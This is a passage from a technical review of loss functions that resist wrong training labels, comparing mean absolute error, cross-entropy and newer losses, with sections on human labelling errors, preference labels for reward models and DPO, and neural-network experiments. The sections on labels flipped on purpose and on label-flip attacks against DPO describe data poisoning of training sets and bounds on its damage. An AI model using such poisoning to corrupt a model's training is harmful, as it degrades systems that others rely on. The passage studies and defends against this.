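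A network's clean MAE can approach zero but not reach it, because softmax outputs never quite reach 1. Ghosh and colleagues give no bound for this case, but one for MAE follows from the argument behind Theorem 2. Since the predicted probabilities add up to 1, the expected noisy MAE equals a constant for each class plus the sum of 2(t_y − t_i)u_i over the wrong labels. The clean MAE is the sum of 2u_i over the same labels, so the noisy MAE weights each of these terms by t_y − t_i. If the smallest of these weights is g, the noisy minimiser has a clean risk of at most ρ/g. In the vehicle table g is 0.5, so the noise can at most double the clean MAE. If ρ is zero but cannot be attained, a network whose noisy risk is within δ of its infimum has a clean MAE of at most δ/g.

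When classes overlap, the clean MAE can't approach zero, and class-conditional noise can then make a model learn to predict the wrong class, whatever the loss. Suppose an input belongs to class 1 with probability 0.6 and to class 2 with probability 0.4. Annotators mislabel 30% of class 1 examples but never mislabel class 2. The noise meets the condition of Theorem 3, but the recorded label is 1 with probability only 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. An unrestricted model minimises MAE by giving class 2 a probability of 1, and minimises cross-entropy by giving it 0.58. Either way, the model predicts class 2, which is wrong 60% of the time, whereas predicting class 1 would be wrong 40% of the time.

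Another loss can't fix this unless it uses the flip rates, because class 2 is the more common recorded label. The recorded probability of class 1 is 0.7 times the true one, so someone who knows the rates can correct for them by predicting class 1 whenever its recorded probability is above 0.35.

Manwani and Sastry suggest treating the most likely class at each input as its correct label and counting every other label as noise, which makes the clean risk zero by definition. In this example, class 1 would be the correct label and 58% of labels would be wrong, above the 50% limit for two classes.

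Ghosh and colleagues also tested class-conditional noise on real data, without knowing whether the lowest clean risk was zero. For each experiment they generated a random table of flip probabilities that met the theorem's condition on those probabilities. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from about 99% to 97.1% with MAE and to 57.8% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 78% to 61% with MAE and to 49% with cross-entropy. Squared error, which isn't symmetric, did about as well as MAE on CIFAR-10, at 62%.

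### How uneven human errors are

Label error rates can differ greatly between classes in the same dataset. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories and found that about 10.5% had wrong labels. The rate was 1.5% in the résumé category and 31.3% in the letter category. Larson and Leach suggest that errors arise where two categories are close in meaning, such as letters and memos. The original release did not define its categories, so they had to write their own criteria.

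Some human labels violate even the weaker condition of Theorem 3. Wei and colleagues paid workers to relabel CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and 40% of the new labels were wrong. Most classes had only a few common confusions. For example, about 20% of the snake and worm images had the other animal's label. The most common label for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong. If the errors depended only on the class, an unrestricted model that minimised the noisy MAE would misclassify every image in these three classes.

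Some of these errors are debatable. In pictures of a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

Wei and colleagues found that labeling errors in CIFAR-10 also vary within a class, depending on the image's features. They compared the human labels with artificial ones that were flipped with the same probabilities for each class, regardless of the image. The two sets differed far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶).

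This makes training harder. The noisiest version of their CIFAR-10 labels uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one, which makes 40% of the labels wrong. A network trained on them with cross-entropy was 77.7% accurate, 9 points lower than when it was trained on artificial labels with the same class-level flip probabilities. Networks also memorised the human errors more readily than the artificial ones, which Wei and colleagues attribute to people making mistakes on misleading images. But on CIFAR-100 the gap was only 1.2 points, and a few methods did slightly better with the human labels.

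*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in text. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs of sentences. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for the rest. Part of this link may be circular, because Chew and colleagues used the same annotations to decide which pairs were ambiguous. If errors do cluster on ambiguous inputs, the noise is highest where the classes overlap, and no classifier can bring the clean MAE close to zero there.

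An ambiguous boundary between classes can also make it unclear which labels are wrong. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026), students labelled webcam pictures of Mount Fuji by how visible the mountain was. When the reference label was "cloudy", the students chose "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21% of the time. If the reference labels are right, this class fails the condition of Theorem 3 by a wide margin. But the reference labels come from one person, who relabelled 232 pictures three months later and changed 54% of the labels.

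After Bible and colleagues merged the four visibility classes into "good" and "poor", the students' votes matched the reference 90% of the time, up from 49%. Merging classes that people confuse can therefore restore the condition of Theorem 3, but the resulting classifier is less detailed.

The pattern of errors also affects methods designed for noisy labels. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, blurred or otherwise degraded images and had a varied group of classifiers label them. A dog in a low-contrast picture may then get the label "cat". Two popular methods, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of these labels in ways they did not when unreliable labellers produced a similar amount of noise. A method's results at one noise rate may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles a different pattern of errors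 at the same rate.

### Labels flipped on purpose

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts training data to damage the resulting model. The label flips are then not random, so none of the theorems in the 2017 paper applies. But MAE still has a weaker guarantee, because its value always lies between 0 and 2.

Suppose that the attacker changes a fraction ε of the labels. Each change alters the loss on one example by at most 2, so the risk of any classifier changes by at most 2ε. Write R for the clean risk and R′ for the risk with the poisoned labels, and let f* and f′ be their minimisers. Then

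R(f′) ≤ R′(f′) + 2ε ≤ R′(f*) + 2ε ≤ R(f*) + 4ε

The middle inequality holds because f′ minimises R′, and the other two use the limit of 2ε. The attack therefore raises the minimiser's clean risk by at most 4ε. The argument also works for any model class, for the average loss on a finite sample, and for an attacker who replaces inputs as well as labels.

This also limits the error rate. A model that misclassifies an input gives the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so its MAE on that input is at least 1. The error rate is therefore at most the clean MAE. If the lowest clean MAE is 0.02 and the attacker flips 2% of the labels, the minimiser misclassifies at most 10% of inputs.

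An attacker can come close to the limit of 4ε. Suppose the model class contains only a perfect classifier and one that is confidently wrong on 4% of inputs. Flipping slightly more than half of the labels on those inputs, or just over 2% of all labels, can give the worse classifier the lower risk on the noisy labels. Its clean MAE is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, which is almost 4ε. Symmetric noise at the same rate would leave the perfect classifier with the lower risk.

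Cross-entropy has no such limit, because a single changed label can alter the loss by any amount. Take a two-class model that is right everywhere, with a gap of 100 between its two scores. Flipping 1% of the labels raises its average loss from almost zero to about 1. That is worse than the 0.69 for a model that gives each class a probability of 0.5 everywhere. Training can often avoid this by shrinking the scores, but a linear model with smaller scores may misclassify other examples, as happens with Long and Servedio's four points. If the designer keeps every predicted probability above 0.001, cross-entropy can't exceed 6.9, and the same argument gives a limit of 13.8ε.

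### Preference labels for language models

Developers often train language models on preference labels. A person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score r, and estimates the probability that answer a is better than answer b as

1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Predicting which of two answers is preferred is classification with two classes. The margin is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other, and the usual loss is the logistic loss of the margin. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss but trains the language model without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began.

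Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, studied one-sided errors in these labels. For example, annotators who tend to click the first answer make more mistakes when the second answer is better. Let ε_1 be the error rate when the first answer is better and ε_2 the error rate when the second is. Swapping the two answers and reversing the label leaves the margin unchanged, so doing both with probability 1/2 for each pair doesn't change the risk of any reward model.

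After these swaps, the first answer is better in half of the pairs, and the average error rate is the same whichever answer is better. If s is the share of pairs in which the first answer was originally better, that rate is

sε_1 + (1 − s)ε_2

With s = 0.8, ε_1 = 0 and ε_2 = 0.5, it is 10%. Nishimori and colleagues conclude that one-sided noise is equivalent to symmetric noise, so a symmetric loss ranks reward models the same way with noisy labels as with clean ones. They also prove that, with unlimited data, the best reward model under such a loss ranks the answers correctly. A language model trained on these rewards then gives better answers on average than it did before. As with class probabilities, a symmetric loss recovers only the order of the answers, not how much better one is than another.

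The equivalence also requires symmetric noise, which means the error rate must be the same for every pair, not just on average. This holds if the answers originally appeared in random order, because each pair then has an error rate of (ε_1 + ε_2)/2 whichever answer is better. A habit of clicking on the first answer then doesn't change the ranking of reward models under a symmetric loss.

If the order depends on where the answers came from, the result can fail. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who favours answers from GPT-4 over those from the older GPT-3, whatever their quality. Suppose that GPT-4's answer always comes first, that it is better with probability 0.4, and that annotators mislabel 40% of the cases in which it is worse. They then mark it as better with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The formula gives an error rate of 24%, well below one half, yet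 training with either the logistic loss or a symmetric loss will favour the wrong answer. Swapping the answers doesn't help, because the annotators are biased towards GPT-4, not towards a position on the screen.

A reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't fit a separate margin for every pair. The logistic loss tolerates symmetric noise when the model is unrestricted, but that guarantee doesn't cover reward models, so a symmetric loss may have an advantage even when the noise is symmetric.

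Nishimori and colleagues tested this only with symmetric flips. In their first experiment, the inputs were pairs of handwritten digits, and the larger digit was usually preferred. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs and measured how often the models gave the larger digit the higher score, averaged over five runs.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
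| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

With noisy labels, the ramp and sigmoid losses were clearly better than the logistic loss, but their accuracy still fell by more than 20 points at 40% noise. The unhinged loss was the least accurate without noise, which fits its earlier results, which were stable but sometimes inaccurate.

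### Methods that need the noise rate

If developers know the noise rate ε, they can correct the loss instead of choosing a symmetric one. Robust DPO, from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), replaces the logistic loss ℓ(m) at margin m with

((1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m))/(1 − 2ε)

Averaging this over the random flips gives exactly ℓ(m) at the clean margin, so the noisy risk equals the clean risk. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the corrected loss simplifies to

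ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε)

Apart from a constant, this is the logistic loss plus a multiple of the unhinged loss. The multiple is 0.33 at 20% noise and 2 at 40% noise, and it grows without limit as the noise rate approaches 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, where the correction is modest.

The theory behind robust DPO assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, whereas a symmetric loss doesn't need it. In practice, *Provably Robust DPO* selects the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. A wrong value can make training reward ever more extreme scores. For example, if the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 30%, the average loss at a clean margin of m becomes ℓ(m) − 0.25m, which keeps falling as the margin grows.

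Nishimori and colleagues compared both approaches on a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They used 20,000 training pairs from each of two datasets. People labeled the pairs in Anthropic HH, while the labels in UltraFeedback are based on ratings by GPT-4. The table shows how often another model, GPT-4o mini, judged each trained model's answers more helpful than reference answers.

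| Method | Needs the noise rate? | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Conservative DPO | Yes | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Robust DPO | Yes | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO loss | No | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
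| Sigmoid | No | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Conservative DPO averages the losses for the two possible labels, weighted by the noise rate. The ROPO loss mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses. The full ROPO method also filters out suspicious examples, a step this comparison omitted.

Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, even though it used the true rate of added flips. But the formula for robust DPO in the paper's appendix adds the loss for the reversed label instead of subtracting it. If the code had the same error, the experiment did not test robust DPO.

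The sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 and 5.2 points at 40% noise, but it was already 1.3 and 3.0 points ahead with no added flips. This initial lead could come from errors in the original labels or from something unrelated to noise. The researchers averaged over ten random seeds for generating answers, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models. They also note that annotators are more likely to mislabel two similar answers than two very different ones, and neither their theory nor their artificial flips cover this.

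*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who can flip a limited number of preference labels. Flipping a label changes the logistic loss by exactly the margin. In a log-linear model the margin is a linear function of the weights, so each flip shifts the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the weights. This makes it possible to bound the worst damage from a given number of flips.

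The proposed defences trim examples from the training objective, and the bounds account for both the harm from trimming clean data and the effect of the flipped labels that remain. In experiments on three preference datasets, trimming worked well against attacks on the most influential labels, and regularisation limited how far a more targeted attack could move the model. So far, the guarantees cover only log-linear models.

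## Tests on neural networks: cross-entropy fits wrong labels, mean absolute error learns slowly

When some training labels are wrong, neural networks usually lose much less accuracy with mean absolute error (MAE) than with cross-entropy. The 2017 theorem alone does not explain this, because a large network can also bring the average MAE on its training set close to zero by memorising the wrong labels. MAE slows this memorisation because its gradient is tiny for any example whose label the network gives a low probability. The same small gradient slows the learning of correct labels, and with 100 classes a network trained with plain MAE learns very little even from clean data.

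### The 2017 experiments

Ghosh and colleagues tested cross-entropy, MAE and squared error on two image datasets and four text datasets. They changed training labels at random, left the test labels clean and averaged each result over six runs. Their models ranged from a linear classifier for 20 Newsgroups, a set of online forum posts, to a network with four convolutional layers for CIFAR-10. The table shows test accuracy with clean training labels and with 60% symmetric noise. For the IMDB film reviews, the noise rate was 30% instead, because they have only two classes and the limit for two classes is 50%.

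| Dataset | Classes | Cross-entropy, clean | Cross-entropy, noisy | MAE, clean | MAE, noisy | Squared error, clean | Squared error, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.4% | 58.9% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 78.1% | 30.8% | 78.1% | 53.3% | 80.7% | 52.6% |
| RCV1 | 50 | 91.3% | 79.1% | 87.3% | 86.4% | 90.1% | 86.8% |
| Reuters newswire | 46 | 78.4% | 46.7% | 80.8% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 40.8% |
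| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 80.1% | 64.4% | 78.9% | 73.2% | 80.0% | 63.5% |
| IMDB | 2 | 88.1% | 64.7% | 88.1% | 73.5% | 88.2% | 65.1% |

On MNIST, label noise reduced accuracy by 40 points with cross-entropy and by about one point with MAE. Accuracy also fell less with MAE on the other five datasets, but MAE did not always give the more accurate classifier. On RCV1, a large collection of news stories, cross-entropy was four points ahead with clean labels and half a point ahead with 30% noise.

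Ghosh and colleagues rank squared error between MAE and cross-entropy in robustness. It nearly matched MAE on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But on Reuters newswire and 20 Newsgroups, it was less accurate than cross-entropy at both noise rates they tested, so its bounded sum over the labels did not help there.

The size of MAE's lead also depends on dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random units during training. Most of these networks used it. Ghosh and colleagues observed that more dropout made cross-entropy less sensitive to noise, whereas on MNIST, MAE kept almost the same accuracy without dropout.

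### Why MAE lost accuracy on CIFAR-10

With MAE, accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 78.1% to 53.3%. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the risk but not training on a finite sample. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls when the lowest possible risk is large or when there are too few examples. A large minimum risk cannot be the reason here, because the theorem holds under symmetric noise whatever the minimum is.

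A shortage of examples is a more plausible explanation. With ten classes and 60% of labels wrong, all differences in risk shrink to a third, so the usual bounds require nine times as many examples for the same guarantee. By those bounds, the 50,000 noisy labels of CIFAR-10 give the same guarantee as about 5,600 clean ones. MNIST has a similar number of examples and the same noise, but its handwritten digits are much easier to tell apart than CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles.

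The number of examples cannot explain the whole drop, though. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained a different network with MAE on the same images at the same noise rate, and its accuracy fell from 88.8% to 77.3%, less than half the drop in 2017. Some of the 2017 drop must have come from the network or from the way Ghosh and colleagues trained it.

### Networks can memorise any labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class. A network with 1.6 million weights learned to reproduce all 50,000 random labels. It classified 9.8% of test images correctly, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network matched 95.2% of more than a million labels chosen at random from 1,000 classes, although the researchers had not adjusted any training settings for the task. Training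 on random labels took only moderately longer than training on the true ones.

They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels for n examples with d input values each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than image classifiers usually have.

These results undermine the finite-sample guarantees for MAE. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks' Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum, because the networks can match almost any labels. Bounds that depend on this complexity, including the repaired version of Theorem 4, are then too loose to guarantee anything.

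When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So the networks had learned something general from the correct labels and memorised the wrong ones.

Networks trained with cross-entropy usually fit the correct labels before the wrong ones. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) trained a network with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise and tracked the probability it gave to each training label. For wrong labels, this probability stayed low at first, then grew quickly as the network began to overfit.

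Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, attribute the delay in fitting wrong labels to gradients agreeing more among correctly labelled examples than among mislabelled ones. Photographs of trucks share features, so a training step that helps with one truck tends to help with others. If a few trucks are labelled "frog" and a few others "ship", their gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. Once the network fits the correctly labelled examples well, their gradients become small, and the wrong labels make up most of what is left to learn.

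### What the theorem leaves unexplained

Suppose that 40% of the labels in a training set are wrong. A network that assigns probability 1 to the true class of every image has an MAE of 0 on each correct label and 2 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.8. A network that has memorised all the training labels has an average close to zero. By the theorem, the accurate network would have the lower MAE on new images with noisy labels, but training minimises MAE only on the training set, where the memorising network's is lower.

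MAE's advantage must therefore come from training that stops before it reaches the lowest average MAE. In *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019) measured where it stops by training the same type of network with each loss on CIFAR-10, with 40% of labels wrong, and checking how many training labels each network reproduced.

| Loss | Correct training labels reproduced | Wrong training labels reproduced | Test accuracy |
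|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 96.2% | 75.0% | 63.3% |
| MAE | 74.3% | 8.1% | 66.9% |

The MAE network matched only about 48% of all training labels, compared with 88% for the cross-entropy network. Every label a network fails to match adds at least 1 to its total MAE, so the MAE network's average was at least 0.52. The cross-entropy network probably had a lower average MAE than the network trained to minimise it.

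The network trained with mean absolute error fit almost none of the wrong labels, but it also failed to fit a quarter of the correct ones, and its test accuracy was less than four percentage points higher than that of the network trained with cross-entropy.

### Symmetric losses and memorisation

Patel and Sastry (2021), in *Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied whether symmetric losses in general prevent memorisation. Most of their experiments used the robust log loss, a symmetric loss that compares the probability of the label with those of the other classes:

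log((α + 1)/α) − log(α + u_y) + (the average of log(α + u_i) over the other classes)

Here α is a positive constant that keeps the logarithms finite. Summing the loss over all K labels cancels every term that depends on the prediction, leaving K log((α + 1)/α).

They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at noise rates of 0, 20%, 40% and 60%. With cross-entropy, training error fell almost to zero at every noise rate, and squared error gave similar results. With the robust log loss, training accuracy on noisy data levelled off well below its value on clean data. At 20% and 40% noise, the difference was about equal to the noise rate, as expected if the network fits the correct labels but not the wrong ones.

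Patel and Sastry also compared each network's predictions on the training images with the original labels. On CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy network's predictions at first matched the original labels more often than the noisy labels used for training, but later they matched the noisy labels more often. With the robust log loss, the predictions matched the original labels more often throughout training.

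In a further test, they divided squared error by its sum over all labels, which makes the loss symmetric, and the network no longer fitted all the noisy labels. Dividing also changes the gradients, so this result does not show that symmetry itself prevents memorisation.

Their explanation relies on the theorem that a symmetric loss ranks networks by risk in the same order with and without noise. They expect the local minima of the average training loss to behave in roughly the same way. But a network that has memorised every label has an average robust log loss close to its minimum of zero, so the average loss on the training set does not preserve the order for such networks.

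There is also direct evidence that MAE only delays memorisation. When Ou and Zhang trained with MAE on MNIST for much longer than usual and never reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the network eventually fitted the wrong labels too. Patel and Sastry had stopped after 100 or 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. Ou and Zhang also found that cross-entropy could resist the noise on MNIST if they raised or lowered the learning rate.

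Newer losses have the same weakness. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* shows the test accuracy of two of them on CIFAR-100 during training. One is generalised cross-entropy, a compromise between cross-entropy and MAE. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but under several kinds of noise it later levelled off or declined.

### The gradient of MAE

For cross-entropy, the gradient in the scores is u minus the one-hot label. For MAE, which is 2 − 2u_y, one needs the derivatives of the softmax output u_y. Its derivative is u_y(1 − u_y) with respect to the score of the labelled class and −u_y u_i with respect to the score of any other class i. Multiplying both by −2 gives

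2u_y × (u − one-hot label)

The MAE gradient therefore has the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient but is 2u_y times as long. For u = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and label 3, the MAE gradient is (0.14, 0.04, −0.18) and the cross-entropy gradient is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the score of the labelled class.

| Probability of the label, u_y | Cross-entropy, 1 − u_y | MAE, 2u_y(1 − u_y) |
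|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Cross-entropy adjusts the network most on examples whose labels the network assigns the lowest probability, while mean absolute error (MAE) adjusts it most when the label's probability is one half and very little when that probability is near 0 or 1.

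Zhang and Sabuncu had described MAE differently. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the network's weights is the gradient of −u_y, divided by u_y, while the gradient of MAE has no such division. They concluded that MAE treats all examples equally. Wang and colleagues pointed out that the softmax makes the gradient of u_y very small when u_y is close to 0 or 1. Both formulas are correct, but only the one written in terms of the scores shows how much influence each example has.

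This accounts for much of MAE's resistance to wrong labels. Once a network has learned what trucks look like, it gives the label "frog" a probability near zero for a truck mislabelled as a frog, and under MAE the example then has almost no effect on training. Ou and Zhang measured this on CIFAR-10 by dividing the average weight of correctly labelled examples by that of mislabelled ones. Under symmetric noise, the ratio was between 0.39 and 0.77 for cross-entropy, so mislabelled examples had more weight on average than correctly labelled ones. For MAE, it was between 3.2 and 3.6.

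The ratio for MAE was only 1.32 with the human labelling errors that Wei and colleagues collected. A network may well give a moderate probability to the wrong label of a misleading image, and MAE's gradient is largest at moderate probabilities.

The factor 2u_y depends only on the probability the network gives the label, not on whether the label is right. A correct label on an unusual photograph, such as a truck seen from above, can also have a probability near zero. Cross-entropy gives such an example a large gradient until the network has learned it, while MAE gives it as little influence as a wrong label.

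### More classes, smaller first steps

An untrained network gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K, so every label starts with a low probability. With ten classes, the gradient for the labelled class is about 0.9 under cross-entropy and 0.18 under mean absolute error. With 100 classes it is 0.99 and 0.02, and with 1,000 classes 0.999 and 0.002.

A small MAE gradient also grows slowly, because it increases only as u_y does. Suppose training adjusted the labelled class's score for one example directly, in small steps proportional to the gradient. With ten classes, raising u_y from 1/K to one half would take about twice as many steps with MAE as with cross-entropy. It would take about ten times as many with 100 classes and 64 times as many with 1,000.

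A real network shares its weights among all examples, which can make MAE's slow learning worse. With 100 classes, an example whose label has reached a probability of 0.5 gets 25 times as large a gradient under MAE as one whose label is still at 0.01. The first classes the network learns can therefore dominate training, while the others remain unlearned. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change this ratio, and Wang and colleagues report that it didn't help when they tried it.

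When Zhang and Sabuncu trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, the best test accuracy MAE reached in 2,000 epochs was 38.3%, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. They used Adam, a training method that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. Adam largely compensates for uniformly small gradients, so MAE's slow learning here probably had more to do with the uneven influence of different examples than with the small overall size of its gradients.

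Poor test accuracy could also be a sign of overfitting, but Ou and Zhang ruled that out by reporting training accuracy as well. These are their results with clean labels, averaged over three runs:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-100, training | CIFAR-100, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.98% | 92.96% | 99.97% | 71.02% |
| MAE | 98.67% | 91.93% | 10.32% | 9.85% |

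With ten classes, MAE was nearly as good as cross-entropy, but with 100 classes the network trained with MAE underfitted, misclassifying 90% of its training images. The same network fitted those images almost perfectly when trained with cross-entropy, so it was large enough for the task.

To test whether the small initial gradients were the cause, Ou and Zhang changed how MAE weights the examples. They stretched the curve of weights so that examples with the low probabilities typical of an untrained network received substantial weight. In these runs, plain MAE reached 3.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, and the stretched version reached 71.0%. At 40% symmetric noise, stretching raised accuracy from 1.3% to 60.6%.

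Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, came to the same diagnosis. They found that an untrained network's scores have roughly the same spread however many classes there are, while the range of scores where MAE has a useful gradient moves higher as classes are added. With 100 classes the two ranges barely overlap. To fix this, they add a constant to the labelled class's score during training, chosen so that the average probability of that class starts at 0.15. If all scores began equal, the constant would be about 2.9 for 100 classes and 5.2 for 1,000. With this change, MAE was more accurate than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 even without label noise.

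Ou and Zhang had tried an equivalent shift and got 68.6% on clean CIFAR-100, slightly less than with cross-entropy, so the size of the benefit depends on the details of training. But both groups found that larger initial gradients were enough to make MAE learn, which is strong evidence that small initial gradients had been holding it back. The modified losses are no longer symmetric with 100 classes, so the theorem does not cover them.

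### Which loss comes out ahead

Zhang and Sabuncu also compared the two losses on noisy labels, and MAE did worse at every noise rate on all three of their datasets. At 40% symmetric noise, cross-entropy reached 81.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, while MAE reached 67.0% and 9.0%. This seems to contradict the results from 2017.

Part of the difference comes from when they measured accuracy. They reported each network at the epoch where it did best on held-out data, which can be before a network trained with cross-entropy memorises the wrong labels. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained a smaller network for 100 epochs and measured accuracy at the end. MAE reached 74.3% at 40% noise, compared with 62.4% for cross-entropy in an earlier paper with the same set-up. Stopping early can remove much of the advantage MAE has at the end of training.

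In 2026, Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested both losses again, using an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100. They tuned the penalty on large weights separately for each loss and averaged the results over three runs.

| Dataset and loss | Clean | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 51.9% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-10, MAE | 88.8% | 84.3% | 77.3% | 47.9% |
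| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 77.3% | 47.8% | 29.0% | 14.7% |
| CIFAR-100, MAE | 16.7% | 7.3% | 3.8% | 2.4% |

On CIFAR-10, MAE's test accuracy was about 5 points below cross-entropy's with clean labels and 25 points above it at 60% noise, a slightly larger lead than Ghosh and colleagues had found. On CIFAR-100, MAE was far behind at every noise rate. Even at 80% noise, where cross-entropy got only one test image in seven right, MAE got one in 41.

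MAE also did worse on CIFAR-10 when the errors depended on the class. Researchers typically run this kind of test by relabeling some trucks as automobiles and some birds as airplanes, for example, and leaving other classes alone. With 40% of such labels flipped, cross-entropy reached 75.4% accuracy and MAE 58.7%. The correct label was still the most common one in every class, as Theorem 3 requires, but in the affected classes it led the wrong label by only 60% to 40%.

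MAE's results on these labels also varied much more between runs. At a flip rate of 30%, their standard deviation was 4.8 points, compared with 0.5 for cross-entropy. Ou and Zhang had seen a similar problem in their noise experiments on CIFAR-10. They reported only the best of five runs for each loss, because an unlucky set of starting weights could greatly reduce accuracy.

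## Losses between cross-entropy and mean absolute error, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, researchers have designed many losses that learn faster than mean absolute error (MAE) and resist wrong labels better than cross-entropy. Some give up exact noise tolerance, while others keep it or a weaker form that requires a perfect classifier. On standard image benchmarks, the best of them beat both cross-entropy and MAE under most kinds of noise, but the size of the gain depends heavily on training settings. Researchers who fine-tune language models have since arrived at MAE through different reasoning, and there it helps mainly when the model already predicts the training text well.

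### Generalised cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalised cross-entropy in the same 2018 paper in which they showed how slowly MAE learns CIFAR-100. For a number q between 0 and 1, it is

(1 − u_y^q)/q

At q = 1 this is 1 − u_y, which is half of MAE. As q approaches 0 it becomes −log u_y, because u_y^q is then close to 1 + q log u_y. Its gradient in the scores is

u_y^q × (u − one-hot label)

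so q controls how much the loss discounts labels that the network finds unlikely. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the score of the labelled class.

| Probability of the label, u_y | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | Half of MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.308 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.090 |

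With q = 0.7, the gradient for a label that has reached a probability of 0.5 is about 8 times the gradient for one still at 0.01, compared with 25 times under MAE. The classes learned first are therefore less likely to dominate training.

However, the losses for the K labels no longer add up to a constant. Their sum varies by up to (K^(1−q) − 1)/q, which is 1.42 for ten classes and q = 0.7. With this value, the earlier bound for losses that are not quite symmetric limits the noisy minimiser's clean risk to at most 0.11 above the lowest possible under 40% symmetric noise, and at most 1.14 above it under 80%. The second figure guarantees very little, because the loss never exceeds 1.43.

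If the model can choose its prediction freely, the best u_i is proportional to p_i^(1/(1−q)). For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = 0.7, this gives (0.983, 0.015, 0.002) with clean labels and (0.884, 0.080, 0.036) with 30% symmetric noise. The noise moves the minimiser, but less than it moves the minimiser of cross-entropy. Raising each u_i to the power 1 − q and rescaling recovers the class probabilities, which is not possible with the minimiser of MAE.

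On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, Lemire Paquin and colleagues measured 61.4% accuracy for generalised cross-entropy, 16.7% for MAE and 77.3% for cross-entropy. With 60% symmetric noise, generalised cross-entropy reached 46.3%, well above the other two.

### Symmetric cross-entropy

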